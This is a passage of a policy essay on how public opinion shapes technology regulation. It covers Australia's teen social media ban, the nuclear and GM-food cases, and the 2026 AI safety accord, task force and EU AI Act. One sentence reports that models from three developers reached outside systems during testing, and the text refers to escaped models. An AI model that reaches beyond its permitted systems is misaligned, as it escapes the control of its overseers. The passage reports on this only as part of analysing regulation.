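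Much of that rise came after both leaders backed the idea, so the politicians may have helped create the supermajority. They also had good reason to follow the 61%, because an election was due by May 2025 and neither could safely leave a popular issue to the other. In YouGov's November poll, the two sides were level at 50% each, and 56% of voters were dissatisfied with Albanese.

The government introduced the bill on 21 November. The Senate passed it a week later by 34 votes to 19, with minor parties, independents and some opposition members voting against it, according to InnovationAus' *Australia gets world-first social media age ban* (2024). The House accepted the Senate's changes the next day. The public had only about a day to send comments to the Senate committee examining the bill.

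Parliament could move this fast because it left the hardest question, how platforms should check ages, for later. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, but Fraser and Griffiths (2024) noted in *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* that the bill did not specify what technology to use. The bill left the guidelines to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. Platforms had a year to prepare and faced fines of up to A$49.5 million.

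The social media companies wanted Parliament to wait for the results of a government trial of age checks. They were rich but mostly foreign, employed few Australians and had few allies in either main party. The law also placed little burden on voters. Adults might have to prove their age, but the people losing their accounts were too young to vote. Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* (2025) found that 79% of adults supported the law when it took effect on 10 December 2025, as did 87% of those aged 65 or over.

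The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the middle of that month, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). That is a count of accounts, not of children, and many children had several. Surveys show a much smaller change:

| Measure | Before | Early 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 15 with an account, according to parents | 49.7% | 31.3% | eSafety |
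| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% | eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) |
| Daily use at ages 14 and 15 | 78% | 69% | Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* |
| Daily use above age 16 | 80% | 89% | Barnes and colleagues |

In the second survey, half of the children who still had an account said that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

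Barnes and colleagues followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. They compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it and found no clear effect of the law. But they had designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a gap of ten. Use fell among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose among older adolescents, which may be an early sign that the law was having some effect.

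Even perfect compliance might not improve children's mental health much. Broad reviews of the research have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health, according to *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026).

The government responded to poor compliance by trying to strengthen the law. A June 2026 bill proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). In October the communications minister said the regulator was preparing a case, and the expected targets were Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Reddit and a civil liberties group have asked Australia's High Court to strike the law down. The court heard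 the case in early November but did not rule immediately (The Express Tribune, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026).

Other governments acted without waiting for better evidence. In June 2026 Britain announced plans to keep under-16s off social media, including some restrictions that go further than Australia's. The same government has delayed its AI bill in favour of international talks, but its social media plans show that worry about acting before other countries cannot fully explain the delay.

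### What the cases have in common

| Case | Support | Trigger | Main parties | Industry | Cost to voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear exit | 76% opposed nuclear power | Fukushima and a state election | Agreed after the accident | Strong | Real but hard to see | All reactors closed by 2023 |
| French nuclear power | 77% for giving it up, mostly slowly | Fukushima | Both had long backed nuclear power | Very strong and mostly state-owned | Potentially high | Two of 58 reactors closed |
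| GM crops in the EU | 71% did not want GM food | Food scares and US soy imports | Differed by country | Weaker once supermarkets gave way | Low for shoppers | Few grown, but feed imported |
| GM labels in the US | About 90% for labels | Vermont's law | Members of both backed a compromise | Strong | Low | Weak national law |
| Australian age limit | 77% for the limit | Press campaign and a coming election | Agreed | Rich, with few local allies | Low for adults | Passed in eight days, with poor compliance |

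The size of the majority was again a poor predictor of the result, since the largest one got a weak law and two of almost equal size got opposite results on nuclear power. Agreement between the main parties seems to matter more, at least for getting a law passed. Requiring tests of AI models before release looks like a small burden on voters by these standards, because most would notice only that new models arrived later. A long halt would be closer to the French case, since millions of people now rely on AI at work and might expect the halt to hurt them.

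These five cases cannot establish a rule, however. There are almost as many possible explanations as outcomes, so several theories would fit equally well. Whether an industry was "strong" or a cost "low" is also a judgement, and it is easier to call an industry weak after it has lost.

A bigger problem is that all five cases are well known because the public fight was large or the result was unusual. If a majority disliked some technology in the 1990s and its government quietly ignored them, few people would remember it, so famous cases probably make public opinion look more powerful than it is. Many American politicians also believe that acting on AI risk would let China overtake the United States, and none of these five governments had that fear about a military rival. The cases show how a majority can win or lose, but Gilens's 43% is a safer starting point for estimating how often one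 wins, because it comes from a much broader set of policies.

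## Can a government satisfy voters without reducing the risk?

A government can calm a worried public with a measure that changes very little. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued this in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), with American laws on monopolies and public utilities among his examples. Most people hear that the government has acted against a threat, feel reassured and stop paying attention. Meanwhile, the companies that the law covers bargain with officials over what it will require in practice, and often get much of what they want.

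Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, had made a similar point in private in 1892. A railway president wanted to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created five years earlier to keep rates fair. Olney advised against it, writing that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", although its supervision was almost entirely nominal.

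An empty measure is most likely to satisfy voters when they cannot observe its results, the details are technical and attention soon fades. AI risk fits all three conditions better than railways did, since farmers could at least see what they were charged for freight. Few voters could tell a thorough audit of an AI model from a superficial one, and most will have stopped paying attention by the time the auditor reports. An empty measure can also reduce demand for a real one, because the thermostatic response depends on what voters believe the government has done.

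Edelman's theory is hard to test with public opinion, because voters would also calm down if a law had worked. It is more useful to ask what a measure requires anyone to do, by when, who checks, and what happens to those who don't comply.

### What the promises of autumn 2026 require

| Measure | Duties | Deadlines | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls on frontier models, audits and board oversight | First dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | Auditors who report to the company's board | None announced |
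| US task force | A government report and an incident reporting system | 120 days, for the task force | A working group on the accord | None announced |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared incident alerts | None | Left largely to the signers | No legal penalties |
| Manchester Compact | Still a proposal | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | "Independent checks", not yet defined | Not yet defined |
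| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Already in force | European Commission | Fines and loss of market access |

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It was two pages long, including a page of signatures, and was not legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their frontier models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

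An independent check is close to what most voters want, so voters who saw only the headlines could think they had got it. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

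The four layers closely resemble the rules for company accounts, which have a long record of failures. Independent auditors approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. In 2000, the audit firm had earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, so it risked losing a lot of income if it challenged the accounts. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. None of the accord's four layers provides for inspecting the auditors of AI models.

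The accord has become more specific since September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the signers had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. If the companies name their auditors, the public can check whether they met the first deadline, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditors had enough access to find problems.

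A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in an FTC case about privacy promises. But Duball noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, did get a place on the task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump's description of its purpose, which put keeping America's lead first and protecting Americans' interests second.

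The task force first met on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that late reports of incidents "will not be tolerated", but did not say how they would respond to late reports. California's SB 53 already requires such reports and sets fines. The task force's planned reporting system could still be useful, because officials cannot respond to an escaped model they don't know about.

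The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has even less force. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The words "where appropriate" let a company skip an outside test by saying that it did not think the test was appropriate.

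Burnham's Manchester Compact was still a proposal in early December, so it put no duties on anyone. A government that has postponed its own AI bill can use the compact to show voters that it is working on the problem.

The White House accord did not immediately satisfy most American voters. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that began the day after the signing found them unhappy with how seriously the administration took AI risks. Many respondents had probably not heard of the accord, though, and Edelman's argument is about what happens to public attention over years.

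### What the European Union can do

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they built them. Its strictest duties cover the most capable models. A model is presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any serious risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

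Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

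Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond the Commission's reach, The Next Web reported in October. That would be a serious gap, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that models had reached outside systems during testing. The White House accord has no legal force, but it does explicitly cover training. The Commission may soon have to take a position on the exemption, because it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters.

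Public demand does not seem to have been the main cause of the EU's AI Act. In a 2017 EU survey, 88% of Europeans said robots and AI needed careful management, but few based their vote on the issue. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking the European Parliament's approval as Commission president. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

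ChatGPT's popularity helped get those rules added in 2023, and public concern may have encouraged the members of the European Parliament who wanted them. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the rules with codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI companies to protect. Parliament's negotiators refused, and the final deal in December kept binding duties.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that the EU's approach to AI comes closest to what people want across the seven countries they studied, while the American approach fits worst, even with what Americans want. The EU law matches public opinion fairly well, but there is little evidence that voters compelled it. Voters benefited from officials who had started work before most people were paying attention.

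### Can a weak start lead to binding rules?

Supporters of the White House accord can reply that binding rules often begin as promises. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text says turning its steps into law might eventually make sense. Senator Hawley made a similar argument for his testing bill. He told Roll Call he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "firm it up" so it would continue.

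Promises about AI have become binding before. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Three months later, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, but it did not require the models to pass the tests.

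The duty lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and soon told officials to end the measures that came from it. He has since partly reversed course. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two directives from June 2026 as more cautious than his first approach. A president can turn a promise into a duty without Congress, but the next president can cancel that duty the same way.

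Olney's railway commission lasted longer because Congress had created it by law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates, but farmers and merchants kept complaining about railway charges. In 1906 Congress gave the commission power to set maximum rates, so Olney was right for about 14 years. Voters don't pay a regular charge for AI risk, so similar pressure is less likely to last unless serious incidents keep happening.

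Weak steps can make later laws easier to pass. If the six companies hire auditors and agree on standards, Congress could require the same of every developer at little extra cost to the six. But some people who like the accord see it as a replacement for legislation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but noted that it left questions unanswered. Congress could pass a law that takes effect only if the companies miss their own deadlines.

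### Would one country's law make anyone safer?

Even a strict law might not reduce the risk much if the danger comes from several countries. Johnson's warning that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China depends on the claims that American developers would slow down, Chinese developers would not, and China would then lead in a technology with great military value. In that case, the most dangerous systems would still be built, in a country where American voters and regulators have no influence. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump likewise described AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place".

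Suppose, for illustration, that American systems have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years and all other systems have a 4% chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance is about 9.8%. A law that halved the American risk would reduce the combined chance to about 6.9% if the foreign risk stayed the same. To cancel that gain, the law would have to raise the foreign risk from 4% to about 7%. The fact that other countries develop AI is therefore not enough to support Johnson's argument unless the American law would also make their development much more dangerous.

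A long halt could plausibly shift AI development abroad, because it would give Chinese developers time to catch up and American researchers a reason to move. Required testing is much less likely to do so. During the 45-day wait in Warner's bill, for example, a developer could have worked on its next model. Companies already accept some delay. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. A law that applies wherever a company sells its model, as the EU's does, also removes much of the benefit of moving abroad. But it would not cover a dangerous model that a foreign developer never offered for sale in that country.

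China also regulates its AI developers. Since 2023, it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they may do little to stop a model from escaping control.

National rules may also make an international agreement easier to reach. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while most of Europe kept using them. American producers came to fear stricter rules at home that would not apply to their foreign competitors, and in 1986 their main industry group announced its support for international limits. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes these events in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). American AI companies can now cite competition from China as an argument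 against regulation. If they had to pass safety tests at home, they would have a reason to want Chinese companies to face the same tests.

The comparison is limited because giving up CFCs did not threaten any country's military position. Domestic rules would still help in talks with China. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and the US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company has kept secret. Trump did not want to go much further, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Public pressure for a treaty may also be weakest in the countries where it matters most, since Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

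Europe may soon provide some of the missing evidence. Johnson's case will look stronger if developers respond to the Commission's new powers by withholding their best models from the EU or moving research elsewhere, and weaker if they make their models safer everywhere to keep European customers. Evidence about how Chinese developers make progress matters too. If they rely heavily on copying American models, slower frontier development in the US would slow them as well, but if they can advance alone, a US slowdown would mostly help them catch up.

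The Chinese government's response to a binding American law is the hardest thing to predict. It might match the law, ignore it or try to take advantage of it, and nobody can observe which until the United States passes one. A testing requirement would be a fairly low-risk way to find out, because Congress could relax it if China pulled ahead. A long halt would be much riskier, since the United States could take years to recover a lost lead.
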